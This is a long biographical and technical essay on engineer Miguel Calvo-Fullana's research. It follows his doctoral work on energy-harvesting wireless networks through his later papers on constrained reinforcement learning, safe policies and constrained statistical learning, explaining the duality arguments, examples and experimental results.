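# Miguel Calvo-Fullana: from wireless communications to constrained learning

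## Doctoral training in Barcelona: wireless networks that run on harvested energy

Miguel Calvo-Fullana is an engineer at Universitat Pompeu Fabra (UPF) in Barcelona. He works on optimization and machine learning for systems that must stay within several limits at once, such as a team of robots that has to watch more places than it has members. He has co-authored a group of papers on reinforcement learning under explicit constraints, which is one technical approach to making learned behaviour safe. He came to that subject from wireless communications, where his doctoral work was on small sensors powered by sunlight, heat or motion. Both subjects use Lagrange multipliers, and the main question about his career is how far the mathematics he used for wireless communications applies to reinforcement learning.

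According to the author biography in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, Calvo-Fullana received a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from the Universitat de les Illes Balears in 2010, then a master's degree (2013) and a doctorate (2017) from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC). As a doctoral student he was a research assistant at the Centre Tecnològic de Telecomunicacions de Catalunya (CTTC) in Castelldefels, near Barcelona. He then held postdoctoral posts at the University of Pennsylvania and then the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and joined UPF in 2023. The biography doesn't date the two American posts, but *Stochastic Routing and Scheduling Policies for Energy Harvesting Communication Networks* (Calvo-Fullana, Antón-Haro and colleagues, 2017), posted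 in November 2017, already lists his affiliation as Pennsylvania.

### Constraints, prices and policies

Constrained optimization means finding the best value of one quantity while others must meet stated limits. A choice is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. Write f(x) for the quantity to maximize and g(x) ≥ 0 for a limit. A Lagrange multiplier, or dual variable, is a nonnegative weight λ on the constraint, and the combined expression

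f(x) + λ g(x)

is the Lagrangian. The multiplier acts as a price. A choice that falls short of the limit pays λ for each unit of shortfall, and a choice that leaves a margin earns λ for each unit of margin. The hard limit disappears and a charge takes its place.

For any fixed nonnegative multipliers, the highest value of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best feasible value of the original problem, because the terms it adds to the objective are never negative when the constraints are satisfied. Every choice of multipliers therefore gives an upper bound on that feasible value. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the tightest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between the optimal values of the two problems.

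A made-up example shows how a duality gap can open and close. Suppose a sensor can send one packet, worth 1, using 1 unit of energy, but its budget is 0.5 units. It cannot send half a packet, so the best feasible value is 0. With multiplier λ, the Lagrangian equals 0.5λ if the sensor stays silent and 1 − 0.5λ if it sends. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 1, where both are 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. If the sensor can instead send with probability one half, and the budget applies only on average, the best value rises to 0.5 and the gap closes. Calvo-Fullana's papers constantly use this kind of averaging over random decisions.

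The remaining terms come from machine learning. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The state might be a robot's position and the action its next move. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to favor the actions that bring more reward over time. Constrained reinforcement learning means learning a policy that maximizes one accumulated reward while others reach set thresholds. A primal-dual method can do this by alternately improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers. A constraint's multiplier rises while its reward is below the threshold and falls while it is above.

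The papers from his doctorate contain no reinforcement learning. They do contain the price adjustment, in a setting where its meaning is unusually concrete.

### The thesis and its estimation problems

Calvo-Fullana's thesis, *Estimation and control in energy harvesting wireless communication networks*, is dated 25 July 2017 and is 155 pages long. He wrote it in UPC's department of signal theory and communications, supervised by Javier Matamoros and Carles Antón-Haro, both of CTTC. An energy harvesting device draws its power from its surroundings, so its energy supply is irregular. It may never need a new battery, but at any moment the total energy it has used cannot exceed the total it has harvested, a limit engineers call energy causality. Half of the thesis deals with estimation, where sensors measure something and a receiver reconstructs it, and the other half with control, where the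 sensors are parts of a running system.

The simplest estimation problem has one sensor and one receiver. In *Reconstruction of Correlated Sources with Energy Harvesting Constraints* (2017), Calvo-Fullana, Matamoros and Antón-Haro considered measurements that resemble the ones before them, as successive video frames do, so the receiver can use what it has already received to improve its estimate of what comes next. The task is to allocate the sensor's power over time to minimize the average squared error of the reconstruction. This problem is convex, which means roughly that any local optimum is also a global one, and its duality gap is zero, so they solve the dual problem. They fix the multipliers on the channel's capacity limits, compute the best power and data rates for those multipliers, raise the multiplier wherever the rates exceed what the channel can carry, and repeat.

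For uncorrelated measurements, it works best for the sensor to transmit in every time slot and never lower its power. If the measurements are correlated, the sensor should use energy soon after harvesting it, even if it must then stop transmitting for some slots, because an accurate early measurement improves all the later estimates. Compared with a policy that ignores correlation when it sets the rates, the authors' policy reduced the error by up to 25% when each measurement had to arrive within its own time slot, and by up to 80% when it could take ten slots.

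The problem is harder when there are more sensors than channels. In *Sensor Selection and Power Allocation Strategies for Energy Harvesting Wireless Sensor Networks*, Calvo-Fullana, Matamoros and Antón-Haro (2016) studied how to choose which sensors transmit in each slot, and with what power. The yes-or-no choice for each sensor makes the problem non-convex and in general intractable for large networks, so they proposed two approximate methods. The first lets each yes-or-no variable take any value between 0 and 1 and solves a series of convex problems, each built around the previous solution. It provably converges to a stationary point, which may not be the global optimum. The second selects the sensors by a rule of thumb and then computes the exact optimal power for that selection. It requires less computation, and its solution is a good starting point for the first method. In 20 runs of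 the first method from random starting points, only 1.72% of the selection variables ended between 0.01 and 0.99, so rounding them to 0 or 1 made little difference.

The best policies in both papers rely on a complete schedule of future energy arrivals, which no real sensor has. The authors used these policies as benchmarks and added versions that replan whenever energy arrives. With one sensor, low correlation and no delay allowed, the realistic version's error was about 20% higher than the benchmark's. The control half of the thesis does not use a schedule of future arrivals.

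### Queues and batteries as prices

In the routing problem, the nodes of a network pass data packets to one another until each packet reaches its destination. Packets appear at random at each node and wait in a queue. In each time slot, a node may send one packet to one neighbour, which uses one unit of energy. The classical solution is an algorithm called backpressure, in which a node compares its queue with those of its neighbours and sends a packet where the difference is largest, so that packets move from long queues to short ones. Backpressure assumes unlimited energy, so Calvo-Fullana and colleagues adapted it to nodes whose batteries fill at random.

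For a single stream of packets, each node i has two constraints. Let rᵢⱼ be the average rate at which node i sends to node j, aᵢ the average rate at which new packets appear at i, and eᵢ its average harvest:

aᵢ ≤ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ − Σⱼ rⱼᵢ

Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ≤ eᵢ

The first constraint requires a node to send out at least as many packets as it takes in. Stable queues strictly need slightly more going out than coming in, which the authors note can be handled by adding a small margin to the constraint. The second requires the node to use no more energy than it harvests on average. This is weaker than energy causality, since a node can meet the average and still use more energy in a particular slot than it has available. The authors start from the average because the exact condition ties every slot to all the others, and they correct for the difference later.

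Each constraint gets a price, γᵢ for the queue and βᵢ for the energy. The nodes do not know the averages aᵢ and eᵢ, but they can count what arrives. After each slot, the prices change by the amount by which that slot missed or beat the limit, and they never go below zero:

γᵢ ← max(0, γᵢ + packets generated + packets received − packets sent)

βᵢ ← max(0, βᵢ + energy spent − energy harvested)

This is a stochastic subgradient method on the dual problem. Each time slot gives a noisy estimate of the direction in which to update a dual variable, but the estimate is correct on average.

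The first line updates the length of a queue. The second updates the unused capacity of a battery, because βᵢ always equals the battery's capacity minus its charge. A long queue gives more weight to sending packets, while an empty battery gives more weight to holding them back.

The routing paper applies each correction in full, while the random access paper, described below, multiplies it by a step size ε, so the energy price is ε times the missing charge. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a sensor harvests 1 unit of energy in a slot and uses 1.2. With a step size of 0.5, its energy price rises by 0.5 × (1.2 − 1) = 0.1. Calculating the price from the missing charge gives the same rise. If the battery holds 10 units when full and its charge drops from 8 to 7.8, the price goes from 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 to 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1. If the sensor uses only 0.6 of the next unit it harvests,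 the price falls by 0.2.

Using the current multipliers, a node picks the neighbour with the largest value of γᵢ − γⱼ − βᵢ and sends a packet if that value is positive. This is ordinary backpressure with an added term, βᵢ, that makes a node transmit less when its battery runs low. Calvo-Fullana and his coauthors also derived a "soft" variant, in which the node chooses its next step at random, with probabilities that grow with the same differences. In theory, the soft variant stabilizes the network faster, at a rate of order 1/t after t slots instead of 1/√t.

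The method must still prevent a node from sending on an empty battery. When the battery is empty, βᵢ equals the battery's full capacity. If γᵢ − γⱼ can never exceed that capacity, the value above cannot be positive and the node stays silent. A cap on the queue price and a large enough battery are therefore sufficient. An auxiliary variable imposes the cap by resetting γᵢ to zero once it passes a threshold. After a reset, the node appears to its neighbours to have an empty queue, so for a while they send it packets that it has no energy to forward. Resets were rare in the simulations, and the proof shows that the queues settle despite them.

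That proof assumes that some routing plan satisfies all the constraints with a margin, and that the threshold lies above the optimal queue prices. The margin puts an upper bound on the prices. If a constraint failed in the long run by an amount δ per slot, its price would grow to at least δt after t slots and eventually pass any bound, which is a contradiction. Hence the long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability one, and the queues remain stable. The reasoning does not depend on packets or batteries, and Agorio and colleagues use a similar argument for teams of robots. If the harvest cannot sustain the traffic, the theorem does not apply. Nobody knows the optimal prices when setting the threshold, so in the example the authors could only confirm from the simulation that their threshold of 10 had been high enough.

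The simulated network had 14 nodes. Two were destinations, and each of the others generated 0.35 packets per slot. Nodes harvested 1 unit of energy per slot on average and stored up to 15. After 1,000 slots, the average number of waiting packets was 26.22 under the energy-harvesting form of backpressure, 37% more than the 19.08 under the classical form with unlimited energy. For the soft variants, the averages were 11.97 and 11.55, a difference of less than 4%. Packets took 4.04 slots on average to arrive under the soft energy-harvesting policy and 5.36 under the other energy-harvesting policy. The queue figures come from one run on one small network. The test was also mild, because a node can send at most one packet per slot and so harvests, on average, as much energy as it could ever use. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an irregular energy supply but does not show what happens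 when energy is scarce.

### Sharing a channel without a coordinator

*Random Access Communication for Wireless Control Systems with Energy Harvesting Sensors* (Calvo-Fullana, Antón-Haro and colleagues, 2018) applies the same methods to physical systems that drift out of control unless measurements keep arriving. Each system, or plant, has a sensor that reports to a controller. All the sensors share one wireless channel, so packets sent in the same slot may collide and be lost. Each sensor transmits with a certain probability, without a central scheduler to assign turns, and the problem is to choose that probability.

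The first step turns stability into a constraint on communication. In the paper's example, the state of the first plant grows by a factor of 1.1 in a slot without a report and shrinks to 0.15 of its value in a slot with one. The authors require the square of the state, leaving random disturbances aside, to fall on average to 0.8 of its value in each slot. If reports get through with probability p, this means

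0.15² p + 1.1² (1 − p) ≤ 0.8,

so p must be at least 0.3453. The second plant is slightly less unstable and needs 0.2769. These required success rates join the energy constraint, every constraint gets a price, and the best transmission probability has a simple form. It is half of the following quantity, cut off at 0 and 1: the price of the sensor's own reports times the current chance of decoding a packet, minus the collision probability times the corresponding prices of the other sensors, minus the sensor's own energy price. A sensor thus transmits mostly when its channel is good, its plant is in need and its battery is well filled.

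The sensors have to exchange only some of their dual variables, and the authors prove stability even when the copies are out of date, as long as the delay is bounded. They simulated two plants over 10,000 slots, with an average harvest of 0.5 units per slot. The sensors transmitted with average probabilities of 0.4446 and 0.3558, and their success rates were 0.3607 and 0.2827, a little above the requirements.

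One remark in the paper anticipates later work. The original problem has infinitely many variables, because the unknown is a function that gives a transmission probability for every possible condition of the channel. The dual problem has only a handful of variables, yet the duality gap is zero. A 2019 theorem makes the corresponding statement for constrained reinforcement learning. That step is substantial, because in an MDP an action changes the next state and a good policy must look ahead. A transmission also has consequences, since it drains the battery and steadies the plant, but the authors convert both effects into long-run averages. The remaining choice depends only on the current channel and the current dual variables.

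### The start of the collaboration with Alejandro Ribeiro

The fourth author of both control papers is Alejandro Ribeiro of the University of Pennsylvania. He is not an author of the reconstruction paper, which dates from January 2017, or of four Calvo-Fullana papers from 2015 and 2016 that CTTC's *Publications* page lists with all their authors. In the two control papers, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite earlier conference versions that Ribeiro co-wrote, one on backpressure from a signal processing conference in March 2017 and one on random access from that year's American Control Conference. Since conference papers take time to appear, Calvo-Fullana probably began working with Ribeiro in 2016, and in early 2017 at the latest, while he was still a doctoral student.

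Calvo-Fullana and his supervisors in Barcelona were already solving dual problems by adjusting prices, so he did not learn that technique in Pennsylvania. The papers with Ribeiro add two features to it. The prices change while the system runs, in response to what has just happened, and they guide the decision in every slot. The author lists don't show who proposed these features. The journal versions came out in 2018 and 2020, according to the bibliography page *Miguel Calvo-Fullana*, and by then he had moved to Ribeiro's department in Philadelphia.

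## University of Pennsylvania: constraints as a way to specify safe behaviour

Calvo-Fullana's papers list him as still in Ribeiro's department in February 2020 and in MIT's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics by March 2021. At Pennsylvania he, Ribeiro, Santiago Paternain and Luiz Chamon developed a theory of learning under constraints, which they set out in four papers. Paternain is first author of the two on reinforcement learning, and Chamon is first author of the two on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. Calvo-Fullana is second author of one paper and third author of the others. In engineering the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, so Paternain and Chamon probably deserve the main credit for this theory.

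Calvo-Fullana stayed involved in wireless communications during these years. He worked on robots that serve as mobile wireless infrastructure, and Intel's Science and Technology Center for Wireless Autonomous Systems helped fund the group's paper on safe policies.

### Why the duality gap vanishes

A robot may have to reach its destination quickly, save its battery and avoid people. Designers often combine such goals by giving each a weight and adding them up into a single reward. The weights are hard to choose, because nobody can tell from a weight how the trained robot will behave. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, a paper for the NeurIPS machine learning conference, studied constrained reinforcement learning as the alternative:

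maximize V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m

Here π is the policy, Vᵢ(π) is the expected sum of the i-th reward over time, and cᵢ is its threshold. The sum weights a reward at time t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

Primal-dual methods for this problem already existed, including one that Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor published in 2018. However, there was no guarantee that the duality gap is zero. That is a standard result for convex problems, but this problem is not convex in the policy.

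A made-up example shows why. A robot makes two moves, each to the left or right, and earns 1 if both go the same way. A policy that always goes left earns 1, and so does a policy that always goes right. Averaging the two policies gives one that goes left with probability one half at every move. Its two moves match only half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5.

Averaging the policies' occupation measures avoids this difficulty. The occupation measure of a policy is the share of discounted time that the robot spends in each combination of state and action. In the example, neither policy ever goes left and then right, so the average of their occupation measures contains no such sequence either. It belongs to a policy that chooses the first move at random and then repeats it, which earns 1. Vivek Borkar had proved in 1988 that the average of two occupation measures is always the occupation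 measure of some policy. Every accumulated reward is a linear function of the occupation measure, so for each reward, the new policy earns exactly the average of what the two original policies earn.

Paternain and colleagues used this fact to study how the best achievable reward changes with the thresholds. Given two sets of thresholds and the best policy for each, the policy whose occupation measure is the average of theirs meets the average thresholds and earns the average reward. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the thresholds, so a straight line (with several constraints, a plane) can touch its graph at the actual thresholds and lie on or above it everywhere else. The slope of this line gives the multipliers. With these multipliers, the upper bound from the dual problem equals the best feasible reward, which means that the duality gap is zero.

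The theorem requires that the rewards be bounded and that some policy exceed every threshold by a margin (Slater's condition). The routing proof from Calvo-Fullana's doctoral period needed a similar margin. Randomness plays the same role as it did for the sensor that could not send half a packet, but here it has to operate through a whole sequence of states.

The theorem covers all possible policies, while a neural network can represent only some of them. Suppose that for every policy the network has settings whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in any state. The authors showed that the value of the dual problem then falls short of the true optimum by at most

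(B₀ + B‖λ‖₁) ε / (1 − γ),

where B₀ and B are bounds on the rewards and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. With γ = 0.95, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 20. The loss is also larger when the constraints are hard to meet, since the multipliers are then high. The authors conceded that most networks in use don't satisfy the assumption, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. Their convergence proof further assumes that a learning algorithm can come within a fixed distance of the best policy for any given multipliers.

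They illustrated the result on a grid with two bridges. The short route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with probability 99%. When the program computed the best path exactly for each set of multipliers, the gap effectively vanished. When it took a single learning step instead, the gap shrank more slowly. They also forced the policy to treat neighbouring squares alike. This widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn the task.

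The theorem also assumes a single set of transition probabilities, even if the learner does not know them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval and the policy must meet its constraint in the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive, and it becomes zero when the interval shrinks to a point. The theorem therefore does not cover a robot that must stay safe under any of several possible models of its surroundings. Even where the gap is zero, the optimal multipliers do not always lead to a feasible policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), from Calvo-Fullana's time at MIT, addresses this problem.

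### A definition of a safe policy

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, applied the theory to safety. The journal version appeared in March 2023. They start from a set S₀ of states in which the agent is supposed to remain, such as all positions outside an obstacle. A policy is (1 − δ)-safe for that set if

P(sₜ ∈ S₀ for every t ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

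The probability applies to the whole run. An earlier, much weaker definition applied it to each moment separately. If an agent is in the safe set with probability 0.99 at each of 20 steps, and the risks are independent, the probability that it stays there for all 20 is only about 0.82.

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximize sums of rewards, and the probability of an unbroken safe run is not such a sum. The authors therefore give the agent a reward of 1 for every step in the safe set and discount these rewards like any others. An agent that never leaves collects 1/(1 − γ) in total. The constraint is that the expected total must reach

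c = (1 − δγᵀ(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ) − δγᵀ.

Any policy that reaches c stays in the set up to time T with probability at least 1 − δ. Leaving the set at or before time T adds at least γᵀ to the loss, because earlier steps have more weight. The expected loss is therefore at least γᵀ times the probability of leaving by time T. The constraint limits the expected loss to δγᵀ, so that probability is at most δ.

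With γ = 0.95, T = 20 and δ = 0.01, the highest possible total is 20. Since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.3585, the constraint allows a loss of about 0.0036 and the threshold c is about 19.9964.

This constraint is stricter than the 99% safety it is meant to secure. Suppose a policy leaves the set with probability 0.01 at step 20. If it returns at once, it loses exactly what the constraint allows. If it stays outside for good, it loses 20 times as much and fails, although both policies are 0.99-safe by the original definition. The thresholds are guaranteed to be achievable if some policy is safe for all time with probability 1 − δγᵀ(1 − γ), which is about 0.9998 here. Longer horizons make the constraint stricter still, with the allowance shrinking to about 0.00006 for T = 100. No threshold of this kind below the maximum of 20 guarantees safety for all time. For tasks of fixed length, a similar proven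 result covers the whole task.

In the experiment, an agent moves through a 10-by-10 square with five obstacles towards a goal near one corner. Its reward is minus the squared distance to the goal, which always favours the direct route. The researchers required a safety level of 0.999 for each obstacle, trained the policy for 40,000 iterations with a primal-dual method, and evaluated it 500 times at regular intervals. Average safety reached the required level for all five obstacles after about 10,000 iterations, and the reward settled after about 25,000.

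The final multipliers ranged from 1.128, for a round obstacle in the middle that was easy to go around, to 2.835, for a rectangular one close to the goal. Removing one obstacle at a time and training the agent again tested whether these numbers measured difficulty. The reward improved most without the rectangular obstacle and least without the round one.

They then compared their method with policies trained using the same fixed weight for every obstacle. With a weight of 1.128, the policy was not safe enough. With 2.835, it was safe but earned less reward than the primal-dual policy. This is a weak baseline, since a designer could give each obstacle its own weight. The researchers also proved that weights and thresholds describe the same set of best trade-offs. The experiment therefore shows that the method finds suitable weights without a manual search, but it doesn't show that the method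 can achieve something no fixed weights could.

The guarantee is also limited to the finished policy. During roughly the first quarter of training, the policies did not meet the safety requirement, which is harmless in a simulation but would not be with a real robot among people.

### What a finite sample can guarantee

A classifier makes a prediction and has no future states to plan for, but it may also have to satisfy several requirements. Chamon, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and Ribeiro wrote its problem in nearly the same form:

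minimize E[ℓ₀(f(x), y)] subject to E[ℓᵢ(f(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ

Here f(x) is the prediction for input x, y is the correct answer, and each ℓ is a loss, so lower is better. E is the average over the whole population, which the learner cannot compute because it has only a sample. The question is whether a model that meets the constraints on the sample also meets them on new cases.

Chamon, Paternain and colleagues' first paper on the subject, *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (2020), treated convex losses and tested the method on fairness. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from data such as age, education and working hours. Without a constraint, the network was about 83% accurate, but its prediction changed in about 4% of cases when they switched the person's recorded gender. Limiting the average difference between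 the two predictions cut the share of changed predictions to 0.3% and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%.

The obvious method, which is to impose the constraints on the sample and solve that problem, can fail. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) constructs a case where it almost surely does. There are two candidate models, and the better one lies exactly on the boundary of two constraints. Sampling error in either direction makes it appear to violate one of them, so however large the sample is, the learner picks the other model, whose expected loss is 1/8 instead of 1/16.

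Their own method adjusts multipliers on the sample and compares the result directly with the population problem. To state what it achieves, they used a definition that Chamon and Ribeiro had introduced in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020). A class of models is "near-PACC" learnable if, for any tolerance ε and with a probability as high as one likes, an algorithm with enough data finds a model such that

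- its expected loss is within ε₀ + ε of the best feasible value, and
- it exceeds each limit cᵢ by at most ε.

More data can make ε as small as desired but does not reduce the constant ε₀, which depends on how well the class of models can approximate an ideal function. If ε₀ is zero, the class is "PACC" learnable.

For standard classes of models, the possible violation of a constraint shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples relevant to that constraint, so a hundred times more of them makes it about ten times smaller. A fairness requirement for a small minority may rest on few examples even in a large dataset, as the paper points out.

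The 2021 paper also covers non-convex losses such as error rates, which jump when a prediction changes from right to wrong. The duality gap again vanishes because results can be averaged, this time by dividing the inputs between classifiers. If one classifier makes few errors but breaks a limit and another respects it, using the first for some inputs and the second for the rest gives results in between, without any random choice. This requires that no single input has a positive probability, so that the inputs can be divided in any proportion, and that the ideal class contains every such combination. An actual neural network only approximates that class, which is why ε₀ appears.

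Two later papers without Calvo-Fullana aim to remove the constant. In *AL-COLE*, Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) used an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows more than proportionally with the violation. They proved PACC learnability for the actual class of models, so with enough data the loss comes arbitrarily close to the best feasible value. The proof requires smooth losses and models, and conditions on the curvature at the optimum that are hard to check in practice. They tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Switching a person's gender changed 7.6% of the predictions of the ordinary method's final model and 1.5% of the augmented method's. The ordinary method did about as well when it chose at random among models from different stages of training, but this requires storing and running all those models.

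Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, kept the ordinary Lagrangian and let the class of models grow with the data instead. They proved that the best feasible value can be learned exactly. Finding a model that satisfies the constraints is harder, because several models may minimise the Lagrangian equally well at the optimal multipliers, and the dual problem determines only an average of their constraint losses. One of these models may violate a limit that another meets by a margin. Chamon and colleagues had proved only that a suitable model exists among them.

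Rahimi and colleagues measure this difficulty with what they call the closure-realization gap. If the gap is zero, learning is exact, provided that the solutions found on samples behave regularly as the data grow. If the gap is not zero, an error of that size can remain. Rahimi and colleagues describe the earlier guarantees as leaving a residual error in the constraints, but in the definition that Chamon and colleagues used, ε₀ affects only the objective. Their other main change is that the sample size needed for the guarantee depends on the population, because they proved that no single sample size works for every population when the classes are as rich as theirs.

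### The choice of constraint

All of these results assume that someone has written down the right constraint. The Pennsylvania group responded that constraints are easier to write than weights. Paternain and colleagues called specifying the constrained problem "often considerably simpler", and Chamon and colleagues argued that a limit has a clearer meaning than a weight. This is convincing up to a point. People can discuss whether a 1% risk of collision is acceptable and test whether a robot meets it, but they can't tell what a weight of 2.835 will do until they have trained a policy with it. The multipliers also help people revise a limit, because they indicate how much it reduces performance.

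A clear constraint can still fail to capture what the designer intended. The income classifier had to give nearly the same prediction when only the recorded gender changed. Its average predictions for men and women could still differ because of working hours or marital status, and mathematics cannot settle whether that is fair. In the navigation task, the safe set has to reflect every restriction that matters, because nothing makes the agent obey one that the designer left out.

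Designers often replace a requirement, such as a maximum false positive rate, with a convex approximation that is easier to optimize. Rahimi and colleagues also noted that a model that satisfies the approximation is not generally guaranteed to satisfy the original requirement, and may be needlessly cautious. This is an argument for theories that handle non-convex losses directly, as the 2021 paper does.

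A classifier can also meet a limit on its average loss and still do very badly on a few people. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) extends PACC guarantees to constraints that apply point by point. The guarantee is exact for convex problems, but for others an error remains that depends on how rich the class of models is.

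## MIT: why fixed reward weights can fail, and a method that adapts them

Calvo-Fullana was a postdoc at MIT by February 2021 and probably stayed until he joined UPF in 2023. His host was probably Jonathan How, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics. In *Distributed Filtering with Value of Information Censoring* (2022), he and How had networked sensors share their estimates of a target's position only when the estimates contained enough new information. In a test with five devices on the MIT campus, this cut traffic from 18.03 to 1.67 kilobits per second with a similar error. They extended the method to sensors with different accuracy requirements in *Mission-Aware Value of Information Censoring for Distributed Filtering* (2022). Calvo-Fullana also co-wrote *Distributed Riemannian Optimization with Lazy Communication for Collaborative Geometric Estimation* (2022), which reduces the communication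 needed when several robots build a shared 3D map.

At MIT, he continued working on constrained learning with Paternain, Chamon and Ribeiro. He is first author of both February 2021 papers on the subject, so he probably contributed more to them than to the earlier theory.

### A task that no weights can specify

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives an example where constraints can achieve something that even well-chosen weights cannot. The obstacle experiment at Pennsylvania did not show this. In the example, an agent moves between a central place, R₀, and two regions, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to one of the regions. From a region it can either stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at R₀.

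A correct policy is easy to find by hand. At every step, the agent chooses each of its two permitted moves with probability one half, so in the long run it spends a third of its time in each place. It cannot spend more time at R₀, because it must spend the other two thirds in the regions.

Now replace the constraints with weights, so that each step earns 1 at R₀, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂. The best behaviour depends on the weights:

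- If both are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ at every second step. That leaves half of its time for the regions, which need two thirds.
- If at least one is above 1, the agent stays for good in the region with the higher weight, or in either region if the weights are equal.
- If one is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the agent avoids the region with the lower weight.
- If both are exactly 1, every step earns the same, so every policy is optimal.

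The correct policy is optimal only in the last case, where a policy that never leaves R₁ is also optimal. A learning algorithm that is given only the weighted reward has no basis for choosing between them.

This is consistent with a zero duality gap. The Lagrangian subtracts λ₁/3 + λ₂/3 from the agent's reward to account for the thresholds. With both weights at 1, every policy therefore gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which is the largest share of time the agent can spend at R₀. With both at 0 the bound is 1/2, and with both at 2 it is 2/3. Solving the dual problem gives the correct weights, both equal to 1, and the correct optimal value, but it does not determine a policy. Similarly, the optimal multiplier did not determine how often the sensor limited to half a packet should send.

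The authors proved that the correct policies are always among those that maximize the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. If there is only one maximizer, it is the correct policy and the usual methods can find it. However, a problem with a single weighted reward always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, while constrained problems often require some randomness. When they do, the Lagrangian has several maximizers, and some of them may violate the constraints. This difficulty is therefore probably common in tasks where an agent must divide its time between competing demands.

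### Multipliers as an input to the policy

The solution in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* is to keep adjusting the multipliers while the agent works. Time is divided into epochs of T₀ steps. Let r̄ᵢ be the average of the i-th reward during an epoch, cᵢ its threshold and η a step size. After each epoch,

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (cᵢ − r̄ᵢ)).

This is the usual primal-dual rule. The new part is state augmentation, which means giving the policy the current multipliers as an extra input.

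In the training phase, the program samples many combinations of states and multipliers. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy to maximize

r₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ (rᵢ − cᵢ)

for whatever multipliers it receives. The update rule plays no part in training. In the execution phase, the multipliers start at zero. The agent follows the trained policy for T₀ steps, updates the multipliers, and continues in this way for as long as it operates.

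The authors ran this method on the three-place task with epochs of 10 steps and a step size of 0.5. While λ₁ was below 1, the agent left R₁ as soon as it could. Once λ₁ rose above both 1 and λ₂, the agent stayed in R₁. The share of time in R₁ was never one third in a single epoch, but it averaged one third over the whole run.

If a multiplier starts at zero and never returns there, it equals η/T₀ times the accumulated shortfall. In this example, it reaches 1 when the shortfall is 20 steps. The agent therefore runs about 20 steps behind schedule in R₁, which is 0.2% of the steps in a run of 1,000 epochs. A smaller step size would increase the lag.

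This is very close to Calvo-Fullana's doctoral work on routing, where queue lengths served as multipliers. Here the multiplier measures a backlog of missing visits. The 2021 paper doesn't cite the routing papers, but in both cases the multipliers change during operation and guide every decision. A network node could compute its best move directly from the current multipliers, whereas an agent in an MDP must learn in advance how to behave for every multiplier value.

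### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem makes three explicit assumptions:

- some policy exceeds every threshold by a margin,
- the rewards are bounded, with |rᵢ − cᵢ| never greater than a constant B, and
- the average reward in an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average.

If the policy also maximizes the Lagrangian for the current multipliers, then with probability one the long-run average of each constrained reward reaches its threshold. The expected long-run average of the main reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best feasible value. A smaller step size therefore brings the main reward closer to the optimum but lets larger shortfalls build up along the way. The proof of feasibility resembles the one for routing.

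The assumption of unbiased estimates rarely holds exactly, because each epoch starts wherever the previous one ended. An alternative version of the theorem instead requires long epochs and a condition on how steeply the dual function grows, but its guarantee allows a slightly larger loss of reward. The requirement that the policy maximize the Lagrangian is harder to satisfy, because a trained network is only approximately optimal and has to be so across a range of multipliers. The theorem does not quantify the effect of this approximation error.

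A designer also cannot stop the updates at a good moment and keep the policy. The agent always follows a policy that is best for the current weights, and in the three-place task such a policy either stays in one region or keeps returning to R₀. The agent meets the requirements only by alternating between these behaviours, so if the updates stopped, it would repeat one of them forever and fall short.

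In principle, a designer could save the policies from many epochs and choose among them at random, which gives the same long-run averages. If the policies are neural networks, the designer has to store every one, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour.

An ordinary primal-dual method can also meet the requirements on average if it keeps running, but it has to relearn its policy whenever a change in the multipliers requires a different one. In the paper's test on the three-place task, λ₁ passed 1 at about epoch 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about epoch 390,000, and the shortfall kept growing in the meantime. A policy that takes the multipliers as an input switches immediately.

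### The four-region experiment

A larger test used a 10-by-10 square with four regions, in which the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. The authors trained the policy for one million iterations and then ran it 100 times for 200,000 steps each. Every run met all four requirements. As intended, the agent headed to the 20% region when only that region's multiplier was high, and when two multipliers were high, it went to either of those regions. Regions with higher requirements had higher multipliers on average.

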